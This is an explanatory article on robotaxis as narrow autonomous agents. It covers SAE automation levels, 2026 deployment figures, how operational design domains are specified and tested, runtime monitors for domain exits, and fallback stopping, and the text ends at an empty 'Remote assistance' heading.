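# Automated driving systems as narrow autonomous agents bounded by operational design domains

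## What an automated driving system is, and in what sense it is an agent

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle on a sustained basis, without human supervision. Its most familiar use is the robotaxi, which carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading service in the United States, and several Chinese companies run large fleets of their own. These vehicles work only under specified conditions, such as road type, area, speed and weather, which are called the operational design domain (ODD). Within those conditions, they act in public and in the physical world without a person approving each move. This makes them useful for studying how much independence a machine can have while operating only under limited conditions.

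A rider in Phoenix opens the Waymo app, enters an address and accepts a price, which Waymo bases on the most direct route. A car arrives with no one in the driver's seat. During the ride, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed software that, according to Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions*, determines where the car is, what objects are near it, how those objects are likely to move, and how the car should respond. At any moment, the response might be to slow down behind a cyclist, wait for a longer gap before turning left, or stay in the lane. The car can also change its route during the trip at no extra cost to the rider.

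A Waymo car cannot choose its trips. The rider chooses the destination and can change it or add stops at any time, while Waymo chooses the streets where the car may operate. The car cannot decline a ride or leave the service area to take a route with lighter traffic.

### The driving task and the six levels

SAE International, the engineering society behind the standard vocabulary, calls the part of the trip that the car handles the dynamic driving task. This is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and detecting and responding to whatever is on the road. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, excludes decisions about "whether, when and where to travel". It describes driving as a set of nested loops. Levels 1 and 2 automate some or all of the innermost loop, which is mostly control of the vehicle's motion. Levels 3 to 5 automate both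 inner loops, including all the detecting and responding. Strategic decisions about the trip lie outside the task at every level, so someone else must decide where even a Level 5 system goes.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the edition now in use, defines the levels by the roles of the human and the system in ordinary driving and in the fallback. The fallback is the response when the system fails or conditions no longer match the ODD. Whoever performs it either keeps driving or brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition.

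| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | Who supervises | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warnings or momentary interventions at most | Human driver | Human driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Human driver | Human driver |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Human driver | Human driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Whole driving task, within its ODD | The system | Human, who must stay ready to take over |
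| 4 | High Driving Automation | Whole driving task, within its ODD | The system | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Whole driving task, wherever a human driver could manage | The system | The system |

The largest step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Systems at Levels 1 and 2 are driver-assistance systems, and the term ADS applies only from Level 3 upward. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." A person in a Level 3 car may stop watching the road but, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, must still be receptive to a request to intervene and perform the fallback in a timely manner. Level 4 removes this duty. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes a system that manoeuvres itself to a minimal risk condition if it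 malfunctions or is about to leave its domain. A robotaxi with an empty front seat must be able to do this because there is nobody in the car to hand over to.

A level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so one car can drive at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 a minute later. It describes the role that the designers assigned, regardless of what people do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who has switched on adaptive cruise control and stopped monitoring the road. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. A level records only how the work of driving is divided, so it does not measure how well a system drives. A poor Level 4 system and an excellent Level 2 system are both possible.

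### Generality, capability and agency

The word "advanced", when applied to an AI system, tends to cover three properties, and a robotaxi has very different amounts of each. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, capability is how well it does a given task, and agency is the pursuit of a goal through the system's own actions.

A system can easily rank high on capability and low on generality, or the reverse. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that rates the two separately. The scheme rates AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as narrow but a "virtuoso", a grade that requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It rates the chatbots of 2024 as general but only about as capable as an unskilled person. Newer models have surpassed that level, but generality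 and capability should still be rated separately.

Whether a robotaxi is an agent depends largely on the definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, requires only that a thing perceive its environment through sensors and act on it through effectors, which is true of both robotaxis and thermostats. Franklin and Graesser (1997) require a system to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", which is doubtful for a robotaxi because the agenda is the rider's. Shavit and colleagues (2023) require actions that consistently serve goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. A robotaxi meets the second condition, since nobody specified which gap in traffic the car should choose in Phoenix, but whether a twenty-minute ride counts as an extended period is a matter of judgment. The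 closest match is Wooldridge's 1999 definition, in which agents act autonomously in some environment "in order to meet their design objectives". A robotaxi is an agent in this sense because it selects its own actions to serve an objective set by others.

The framework that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go on to build makes finer comparisons possible. It scores a system from 0 to 5 on each of four scales:

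- autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction
- efficacy, the power to change the environment, which counts for more in a physical setting than in a simulated one or one where people carry out the effects
- goal complexity
- generality

Together, the first three measure agency, as defined above, reasonably well. None of the four measures capability directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored a Waymo car, AlphaGo, the original ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control. The table uses their scores, with AlphaGo's scores used for the chess engine because the two have the same general profile. The capability column is a rough judgement, not based on a score.

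| System | Generality | Capability | Agency (autonomy / efficacy / goal complexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Low: driving and navigation (2) | High in ordinary traffic, weaker in unusual road situations | High (4 / 4 / 4) |
| Chess engine | Lowest: one game (1) | Superhuman | Low: it plays to win, but only on the board (3 / 1 / 2) |
| Chatbot without tools | Broad (3) | Uneven from task to task | Low to middling: it replies when asked, and people act on the replies (2 / 2 / 3) |
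| General AI agent | Broad (3) | Uneven from task to task | Fairly high (3 / 3 / 4) |

By these scores, the robotaxi has more agency than the general AI agent but less generality, so the two need not increase together. Some of the scores are debatable. An efficacy of 4 requires "intermediate" impact in a physical environment, meaning noticeable and persistent change. The effects of one car on one street are mostly local and brief, which would earn a 3 in the same framework, although a fatal collision has permanent effects. Equal goal-complexity scores can also cover what seem to be rather different abilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo car a 4 because it handles route planning, obstacle avoidance and traffic rules while balancing safety, speed and comfort. Those subgoals are the same on every trip, whereas a language-model agent with the same score has to work out new subtasks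 for each request.

The two language models are also long out of date, and a general AI agent built on a current model would probably score higher on several scales. Improving the robotaxi would not raise its generality, because it would still only drive.

### What "full autonomy" leaves out

Waymo describes its vehicles as "fully autonomous" and says this usually means nobody is in the driver's seat. SAE uses "full" only for Level 5, a system that could drive anywhere a person could, which excludes a robotaxi confined to certain areas. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise give Waymo's vehicles 4 out of 5 for autonomy. They reserve a 5 for systems that perform all tasks without oversight or control, and argue that nobody should aim for that level unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its alignment is robust.

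Calling an automated driving system an autonomous agent obscures how much people decide for it. Passengers set its goal when they book a ride. Regulators and companies decide where it may drive, and they can change that without altering the car. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several of them had entered an active construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). Remote staff can also help when a vehicle runs into trouble. Bryan Reimer, an MIT research scientist who studies automated vehicles, thinks companies would earn more trust by being upfront about such limitations (Nusca, 2026).

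A robotaxi is less autonomous in an older sense of the word. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Russell and Norvig, holds that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, found that many writers on agentic AI rely on this remark. By Russell and Norvig's measure, a car that relies on its makers for its traffic rules and its list of permitted streets is only partly autonomous, even with no one in the driver's seat. SAE's levels are based on who is driving, not on where the driver's knowledge came from, so a system can have a high SAE level but little autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense.

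### The scale of driverless service in late 2026

Waymo reported in November 2026 that it provides more than half a million rides a week. In February it was reporting 400,000 a week across six metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which cites the news site Semafor. That is around 18 rides per car per day. Later in October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Waymo had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026).

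Most of this happens in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, based on California Public Utilities Commission data. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles, when they are driving themselves to the next fare, a charger or a parking place.

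Reports differ on how many markets Waymo serves, but the best figure is 15. Waymo's own list names 13 areas where people hail a car through its app, plus Austin and Atlanta, where they book through Uber. Anyone can ride in 14 of the 15, while Las Vegas was still admitting its first riders in early November. Earlier counts are consistent with this total. Quartz (2026) listed 11 cities in July, and Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). CNN's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives a count of 13. That count includes Austin, so it cannot refer to the 13 areas in Waymo's app, and it may be out of date. The number of cities is a crude measure because the areas themselves also grow. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across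 five existing markets within about a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The Chinese operators publish different measures, so they are hard to rank. Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the search company Baidu, covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 and had passed 390 million in total (some 240 million miles) by the end of October, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Its 30 cities seem to include places where it is still testing, such as London and Hong Kong, so the figure is not comparable with Waymo's 15. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). In September it also began driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles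 across 13 countries at the end of July, according to *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

Two other American companies, Zoox and Tesla, started their services later but also get a lot of attention. Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a purpose-built vehicle that has no steering wheel. Tesla, better known for driver assistance, added Tampa and Orlando to its Robotaxi service in July 2026. Electrek called Tesla's active fleet "extremely limited", noted that the company's own second-quarter chart showed growth flattening, and put "driverless" in quotation marks.

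## How an operational design domain is specified

SAE's J3016 standard defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. A list of cities therefore leaves out most of the limits in a robotaxi's ODD.

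Like an SAE level, a domain belongs to a feature rather than a car. Each feature has exactly one domain, so a car with a motorway feature and a parking feature has two. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that writes standards for automotive software tools, gives the example of a motorway feature that works in fair weather by day and by night, and whose single domain includes both. The definition also refers to design, so a domain is the set of conditions that engineers intended the feature to handle. A car may still crash in those conditions, such as on a dry afternoon, or get through a snowstorm that its makers never planned for.

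### From a definition to a file format

J3016 doesn't specify how to describe a domain, so two companies could both promise to operate in "light rain" but mean different amounts of rain. The British standards body BSI (2020) described its PAS 1883, published that August, as the first taxonomy for specifying an ODD. ISO 34503, an international standard published in August 2023, drew on its content. BSI has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to applying ISO 34503 (BSI, *PAS 1883:2025*, 2025).

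ISO's international standard, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets out a hierarchy of attributes and rules for combining them into statements that a regulator or an insurer can read. The standard applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on 3 April 2025. OpenODD expresses such statements in formats that a computer can process, including spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. In an early draft of the language, the line "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain" allowed motorways only in dry weather. Once a whole domain is written this way, software can check whether a planned test lies inside it.

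### What goes into the list

ISO sorts the attributes into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, lanes, junctions, signs and temporary roadworks. It includes traffic lights and movable bridges because they stay in place even when their state changes. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and the data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

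A broad entry in an operational design domain includes every condition within it. Listing "rainfall" without a limit covers even the heaviest rain, so ISO tells the developer of a car that can manage only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, to specify that limit. Attributes can also depend on each other. In another of ISO's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

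The mapped service area that riders see in an app is just one attribute of the domain. ISO classifies it under scenery, as a geofenced zone. A robotaxi inside its service area can still be outside its domain because of fog.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020), an industry group, recommends that developers first choose specific routes, then record their features, test the system on them and exclude whatever the system cannot handle. On a known network, engineers can inspect each blind turn and each dip that floods. Developers could instead start with classes of road, such as "minor arterial", but people apply those labels inconsistently, and one label covers many different streets.

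### The domain on paper and the conditions on the road

An ODD specifies the conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. ISO has separate terms for the conditions outside the vehicle. The current operational domain is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, and the target operational domain is the conditions in the place where a company intends to deploy it. Fog changes the current operational domain but not the ODD. If the ODD excludes fog, the vehicle is then outside its ODD, even if it has not moved.

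ISO is not quite consistent about how the design and target domains relate. It describes the target domain as often larger than the ODD, but shortly afterwards says the ODD can generally be expected to contain the target. Both statements make sense if a city should demand an ODD that contains the target, but ODDs often fall short of this.

ASAM shows how to look for a shortfall by comparing an imaginary city with an imaginary car. The city has dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, and other vehicles move at up to 60 km/h. The car can handle at most medium traffic and cannot handle cyclists, fog or snow, and its top speed is 50 km/h. The speed difference is not a problem, because a car can cope with traffic moving at 60 km/h without driving that fast itself. ASAM concludes that the car may not drive itself in that city because of the other gaps, none of which a map of the city would have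 shown.

### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

Every specification leaves some conditions unmentioned, so its writers need a rule for them. OpenODD's restrictive mode treats unmentioned conditions as outside the domain, while its permissive mode treats them as inside. Writers can apply either mode to the whole specification or to individual attributes, as *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains.

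ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the overall default. This fits the SAE definition, since a system can't have been specifically designed for a condition its designers did not foresee. Restrictive mode is also safer when the writers leave something out. If they forget to list overcast skies, the fleet stays parked on cloudy days and someone soon notices. In permissive mode, a failure to forbid flooded roads may go unnoticed until a car drives into the water.

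Under ISO's rules, a specification that names a geofenced zone includes everything inside it except what the specification explicitly excludes. A company that specifies only a geofence has therefore written a permissive specification, perhaps without meaning to.

### The domain as a set of world states

In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) blames ambiguous definitions of the ODD for numerous misunderstandings. Set notation removes some of the ambiguity. If W is the set of all possible states of the world around the car, the ODD is a subset D of W, and the car is inside its domain whenever the actual state belongs to D.

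Nobody can list the members of W, so engineers describe each state by a fixed set of attributes. Write a(w) for the values that those attributes take in state w, for example "main road, 3 mm/h of rain, 38 km/h", and S for the combinations of values that the specification allows. Then:

D = {w ∈ W : a(w) ∈ S}

ASAM defines the meaning of a specification in much the same way, as a mapping from every combination of values to true or false, even where real conditions change gradually. It compares this to a database query that returns all the permitted situations. S can also restrict combinations of values, which a list of separate ranges cannot do. For example, ISO's speed rule permits driving at 60 km/h and driving in rain, but not driving at 60 km/h in rain.

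A weakness of defining D this way is that two states with the same attribute values are either both inside the domain or both outside it, however much they differ in other ways.

### A specification for a city robotaxi

The table gives an invented specification in restrictive mode. Its rain and visibility bands follow AVSC's, and its speed rule is adapted from ISO's example. Each attribute has four possible values.

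| Group | Attribute | Possible values | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Location | Central district; outer district; airport; elsewhere | Both districts |
| Scenery | Road type | Local street; main road; car park; motorway | All but motorway |
| Scenery | Roadworks | None; beside the lane; lane shifted by cones; road closed | None; beside the lane |
| Scenery | Surface | Dry; wet; standing water; snow or ice | Dry; wet |
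| Environment | Rainfall | None; under 2.5 mm/h; 2.5–7.6 mm/h; over 7.6 mm/h | Up to 7.6 mm/h |
| Environment | Visibility | Over 800 m; 240–800 m; 60–240 m; under 60 m | 240 m or more |
| Environment | Light | Daylight; twilight; night with street lamps; unlit night | All but unlit night |
| Environment | Data connection | Strong; weak; intermittent; none | Strong; weak |
| Dynamic | Other road users | Motor vehicles only; also pedestrians or cyclists; also trams; a crowd filling the road | All but a crowd |
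| Dynamic | Own speed | Up to 40 km/h; 40–70 km/h; 70–100 km/h; over 100 km/h | Up to 70 km/h, or 40 km/h if rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h |

Suppose a car is travelling at 35 km/h along a local street in the central district on a weekday afternoon. Light rain has wet the road, visibility is over a kilometre, the connection is strong, and there are two cyclists ahead but no roadworks. These conditions satisfy every row of the table, so the car is inside its domain.

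An hour later, rain is falling on the same street at 12 mm an hour. The car is now outside its domain, although it is still in its service area. Slowing down would not bring it back into its domain, because the specification does not permit any speed in rain that heavy.

If the traffic lights fail at a dry, sunny crossing and a police officer waves cars through by hand, all ten rows are still satisfied, so software that checks only those rows would place the car inside its domain. Restrictive mode is meant to exclude whatever the engineers did not plan for, but no row mentions hand signals. Whether the car belongs inside the domain depends on whether somebody designed and tested the system for hand signals, which the table does not record. An eleventh row for traffic control would cover this crossing, but other unlisted conditions would remain.

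When rain is close to a threshold, it can be unclear whether the car has left its operational design domain. ISO lets a manufacturer set a time limit, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, so that a brief burst does not count as an exit. The car may not measure rainfall at all. AVSC explains that "moderate rain" in a public description can stand in for how badly water obstructs the sensors, so the label gives people a reasonable but inexact idea of when the service will run.

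### How combinations multiply

Ten attributes with four values each make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, or cells. Testing each cell for one minute would take 728 days of continuous driving, and an eleventh attribute would quadruple that. The rules in the table permit only 4,320 cells, about 0.4% of the total, which would take three days to test. Some of those cannot occur, such as a dry road in moderate rain. Reducing testing this much is one of the main practical reasons for having a domain.

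Testing each cell for one minute would still prove very little, because a cell fixes the road and the weather but not how others behave, such as whether a cyclist swerves. Engineers call the combination of conditions and behaviour a scenario, and a single cell contains countless scenarios. ISO also calls for tests at and beyond the domain's boundary, for example to confirm that the system does not switch on outside it.

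### Domains derived from data

Experts usually write the domain early in development, when they may not know how conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead build it afterwards from records of the conditions in which a system has operated. Each recorded state becomes an anchor point with a bell-shaped curve around it. The height of the curve, between 0 and 1, measures how close a new state x is to that anchor. A formula then combines the heights for all n anchors into one score:

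α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

A state is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using held-out records, so that it should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of ordinary states. If engineers know that certain states are outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby curves until those states score close to zero.

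Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose domain was already known. More than 99% of the states the method accepted were inside that domain. However, for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres, it accepted only about 60% of the states that belonged there, because much of the domain never appeared in the records. The method did far better than a simpler technique that draws the tightest convex shape around the data. When they cut a region out of the domain, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of test points in the gap, compared with 4% for their method.

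A robotaxi with such a cautious domain would make many needless stops. The more serious limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method selects conditions that are well represented in the data, whether or not operation in them is safe. If a fleet regularly drives badly into low sun, its domain will still include low sun. They also did not test what happens when operating conditions differ from the recorded ones.

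### Domains with probabilities

Some cells in a domain occur more often than others, so a test score can mislead if the test set doesn't match their actual frequencies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set that is nine-tenths cats and 86% on one that is nine-tenths dogs. On Germany's actual mix of roughly four cats to three dogs, it scores 90.7%. Similarly, a robotaxi company that tests mainly in sunshine can get a score that doesn't reflect performance in the actual mix of weather.

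Wiesbrock's solution is to divide the domain into classes, much like the cells above, estimate how often each one occurs, and draw test cases in those proportions. Ordinary statistics then gives the number of tests needed:

n ≥ (z/d)² × p

Here p is the estimated failure rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a failure rate of about one in a thousand to within half its value takes about 15,400 tests. A rate of one in a million takes about 15 million, so Wiesbrock suggests combining the method with simulation.

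The calculation relies on a complete list of classes, realistic frequencies and a roughly constant failure rate within each class. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody is likely to achieve such a fine division in practice, but argues that rough frequencies are better than none. An acceptable average can also hide a high failure rate in one class. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's obstacle detector meets its overall target while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. The remedy is to apply the target to each group separately. A robotaxi developer could do the same for rain or darkness.

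### Domains paired with behaviours

An ODD describes where a car may drive, but not what it must be able to do there. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) of Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, add a list of 21 behaviours. Eight are for city streets, including unprotected left turns and yielding. Combining a behaviour with a set of conditions produces a group of tests with pass marks.

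In one worked example, a vehicle has to change lanes on a three-lane highway at night in the rain, while another vehicle cuts into the target lane with 1.5 seconds to a collision. To pass the test, the vehicle must keep a longer minimum time to collision than in good conditions (20% longer in the illustration), limit its sideways acceleration, and be centred in the new lane within three seconds of completing the change.

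This makes a domain much easier to test against, if someone can name the right behaviours and justify the pass marks. But the number of tests again becomes a problem, because pairing the eight urban behaviours with the 4,320 permitted cells gives 34,560 families of tests. Shinde and colleagues present their list as illustrative and know of no published measure of how much of such a space a test programme has covered.

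### Whether an incomplete list is good enough

Developers use machine learning for driving largely because they cannot write down everything a car will encounter. Nobody could define a pedestrian in rules that also cover people in wheelchairs, in carnival costumes or carrying mattresses, so developers train a network on examples instead. It therefore seems odd to specify the system's limits with a written list of conditions, when the difficulty of writing such lists led developers to use machine learning.

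ISO states that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place of deployment. Adding detail only partly solves this, because a very detailed description can become too large to work with, as Hawkins points out in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for the University of York.

On one view, a domain specification has to state that pedestrians may be present, but it does not have to describe every pedestrian. Recognising them is the network's task, and testing measures how well it does this. ASAM therefore treats completeness as relative to a chosen list of attributes. A specification is complete if it marks every value on the list as inside or outside the domain, although the list can always be extended.

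Hawkins recommends starting with a coarse description and adding detail where experience shows that it matters, for instance where a sensor performs poorly in a particular light. AVSC's fixed routes reduce the number of surprises. ISO calls for a fallback manoeuvre when the car leaves its domain anyway.

This is a good answer to the objection that an incomplete list is useless, since the ten rows above rule out more than 99% of the cells. It is less convincing for conditions that nobody thought of. Hawkins warns that developers who leave an important condition out of the domain may also leave it out of the safety work. The fallback has a similar gap, because it starts only when something detects that the car has left the domain. A monitor that checks the ten attributes would detect nothing unusual at the crossing with the police officer, so the car would need some other sign of trouble.

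## How a vehicle detects the edge of its domain and stops safely

A robotaxi's software has to detect by itself that the car is leaving its ODD, or that part of the system has failed, in time to start a fallback. It compares signals about the car and its surroundings with the limits in the ODD specification. If the car is outside those limits, or soon will be, the software starts the fallback and stops the car, for example at the side of the road. The car must then resume driving, with or without human help.

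### From signals to a decision

No single sensor measures whether a car is inside its domain. Software has to combine several signals, and each can mislead.

| Signal | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Whether the car is in its service area and on a permitted type of road | Roadworks may have changed the road since the last map update |
| Localisation confidence | How precisely the car can match its sensor readings to the map | A confident match can be wrong where two places look alike |
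| Weather data | Rain, fog or ice, from forecasts and on-board sensors | A forecast covers a whole district, but a shower may cover one street |
| Sensor health | A dirty lens, a blocked lidar or a failed unit | Dirt may build up too slowly to trigger an alarm |
| Perception | Cones, crowds, and objects that the software cannot classify | The software may mistake something unfamiliar for something ordinary |

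If the limit is 7.6 mm of rain an hour, a shower that fluctuates around that rate could take the car in and out of its domain every few seconds. Besides ISO's time limit for brief bursts, a common remedy is to make the condition for returning stricter than the condition for leaving, for instance by requiring the rain to stay below 5 mm an hour for several minutes.

A monitor that reacts only when the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain may react too late. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on monitors that detect an approaching limit and restrict the vehicle's behaviour before its driving becomes unsafe. In thin fog, for example, a car might slow down and stop changing lanes, then pull over only if the fog thickens.

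The SAE level determines who carries out these steps. At Level 2, the driver has to notice the ODD exit and respond to it. A Level 3 system detects the exit, asks the human to take over, and keeps driving while the human responds. A Level 4 system handles every step itself. An empty robotaxi has no driver to notice an exit that the software misses, as an attentive Level 2 driver might.

### Monitoring conditions and monitoring inputs

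Checking listed conditions is not enough for cases like the police officer's hand signals at the crossing, so engineers can add monitors that look for other signs of trouble. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types:

- An ODD monitor compares high-level conditions, such as position or weather, with written limits. Engineers can verify its rules in advance.
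- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input, such as a camera image, resembles the data used to train the model.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the model's internal activity or output for signs that it is making a mistake.

A model may handle an image unlike anything in its training data well, or fail on a familiar one. At the crossing, an out-of-distribution monitor might raise an alarm if the training data contained few hand signals, but it could also miss the problem because a person standing in a sunny street is an ordinary sight.

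Dario and colleagues tested one simple monitor of each type on a small neural network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness, and rejected extreme values. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections. The table gives the results as percentages of the 2,212 synthetic images.

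| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the three monitors caught about twice as many errors as any one alone, so each type detects some problems that the others miss. But they still missed half the errors and unnecessarily rejected nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this is not good enough for safety-critical use.

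The researchers then degraded the images with effects such as fog, blur and noise. The ODD monitor could not have detected this, because the aircraft's position and angle stayed the same. In the thickest artificial fog, the out-of-distribution monitor caught 96% of the network's errors, but only by rejecting about 95% of all images, most of which the network had handled correctly. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of errors. More sophisticated monitors might do better, and results for runways may not carry over to streets, but the same trade-off between missed errors and needless stops would apply to a car.

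### Vision-language models as domain monitors

Many conditions in a specification, such as worn lane markings or standing water, are hard to measure with a dedicated sensor, and training a separate detector for each would take a lot of work. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models could recognise such conditions without special training. These models learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. The researchers, several of whom work at Volkswagen, collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions and asked the models to identify the condition in each one.

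Accuracy depended heavily on the instructions. When OpenAI's GPT-4o received all 232 conditions as a plain list, it identified the right one in 40% of the photographs. This rose to 73% when the researchers divided the task among five "experts", such as one for signs and one for weather, and told each to reason step by step. Asking the model to recheck its answers reduced the score to 36%. Asking it to identify the type of street first reduced the score to 22%, because mistakes at that stage affected the later answers.

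With the best instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 73%, while two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Molmo, scored 67% and 45%. Ünal and colleagues consider these scores too low for a monitor inside a car, because its mistakes could let the car drive in conditions it should avoid. They see more promise in using the models to check routes in advance, when people can correct mistakes.

Newer models would probably score higher, since these date from 2024 and 2025. But the scores may overstate how well the models would do on real streets, because each photograph showed its condition clearly and the researchers chose the best instructions using the same photographs on which they compared the models. The best instructions also used about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) per photograph and required sending each picture five times, which may be too slow for a moving car.

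### Why a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms

Ünal and colleagues point out that a false alarm can be dangerous too, because it can trigger an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic. False alarms can also be common, because a car spends most of its time inside its domain.

Suppose a car is outside its domain for 1 minute in 1,000. Its monitor catches 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 of the others. In a million minutes of driving:

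- the car is outside its domain for 1,000 minutes, and the monitor catches 950 of them
- the car is inside its domain for 999,000 minutes, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 999 of them

The monitor therefore raises 1,949 alarms, of which 51% are false. If exits were ten times rarer, 91% of alarms would be false, even though the monitor would be just as accurate. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the original exit rate, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one every 9,500 minutes.

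A car can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second alarm before acting. If false alarms were independent, two would almost never occur in a row. In practice they often share a cause, such as a reflection that interferes with the camera for several seconds. Waiting also uses time that the car may need for braking.

### How much time the fallback has

The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, with fairly gentle braking of 3 m/s²:

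d = v² / 2a = 29² / (2 × 3) ≈ 140 m

If the software first recognises a road closure 150 m ahead, it has about 10 m to spare, which the car covers in a third of a second. In that time it has to confirm that the closure is real, choose a response and start braking. This is one reason construction zones on freeways are difficult for robotaxis.

Braking twice as hard would halve the stopping distance to 70 m and leave nearly three seconds to decide, but it would increase the risk that the vehicle behind runs into the car. Driving at half the speed helps more, because gentle braking then takes only 35 m and leaves almost eight seconds. A lower speed limit in the ODD can therefore make up for a monitor that detects problems late. A warning from a car that has already passed the closure can do the same.

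The car also needs somewhere to stop. It can brake in its lane, pull over to the kerb or shoulder, or continue to a safer place if it can still drive well enough. Stopping in the lane is simplest but may leave the car in the path of fast traffic. To pull over, the car must keep steering and detecting obstacles, which may require the sensor whose failure triggered the fallback.

Despite its name, a minimal risk condition is not necessarily the safest possible state. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that SAE's definition requires only a reduced risk of a crash, and the remaining risk may still be high.

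### Remote assistance

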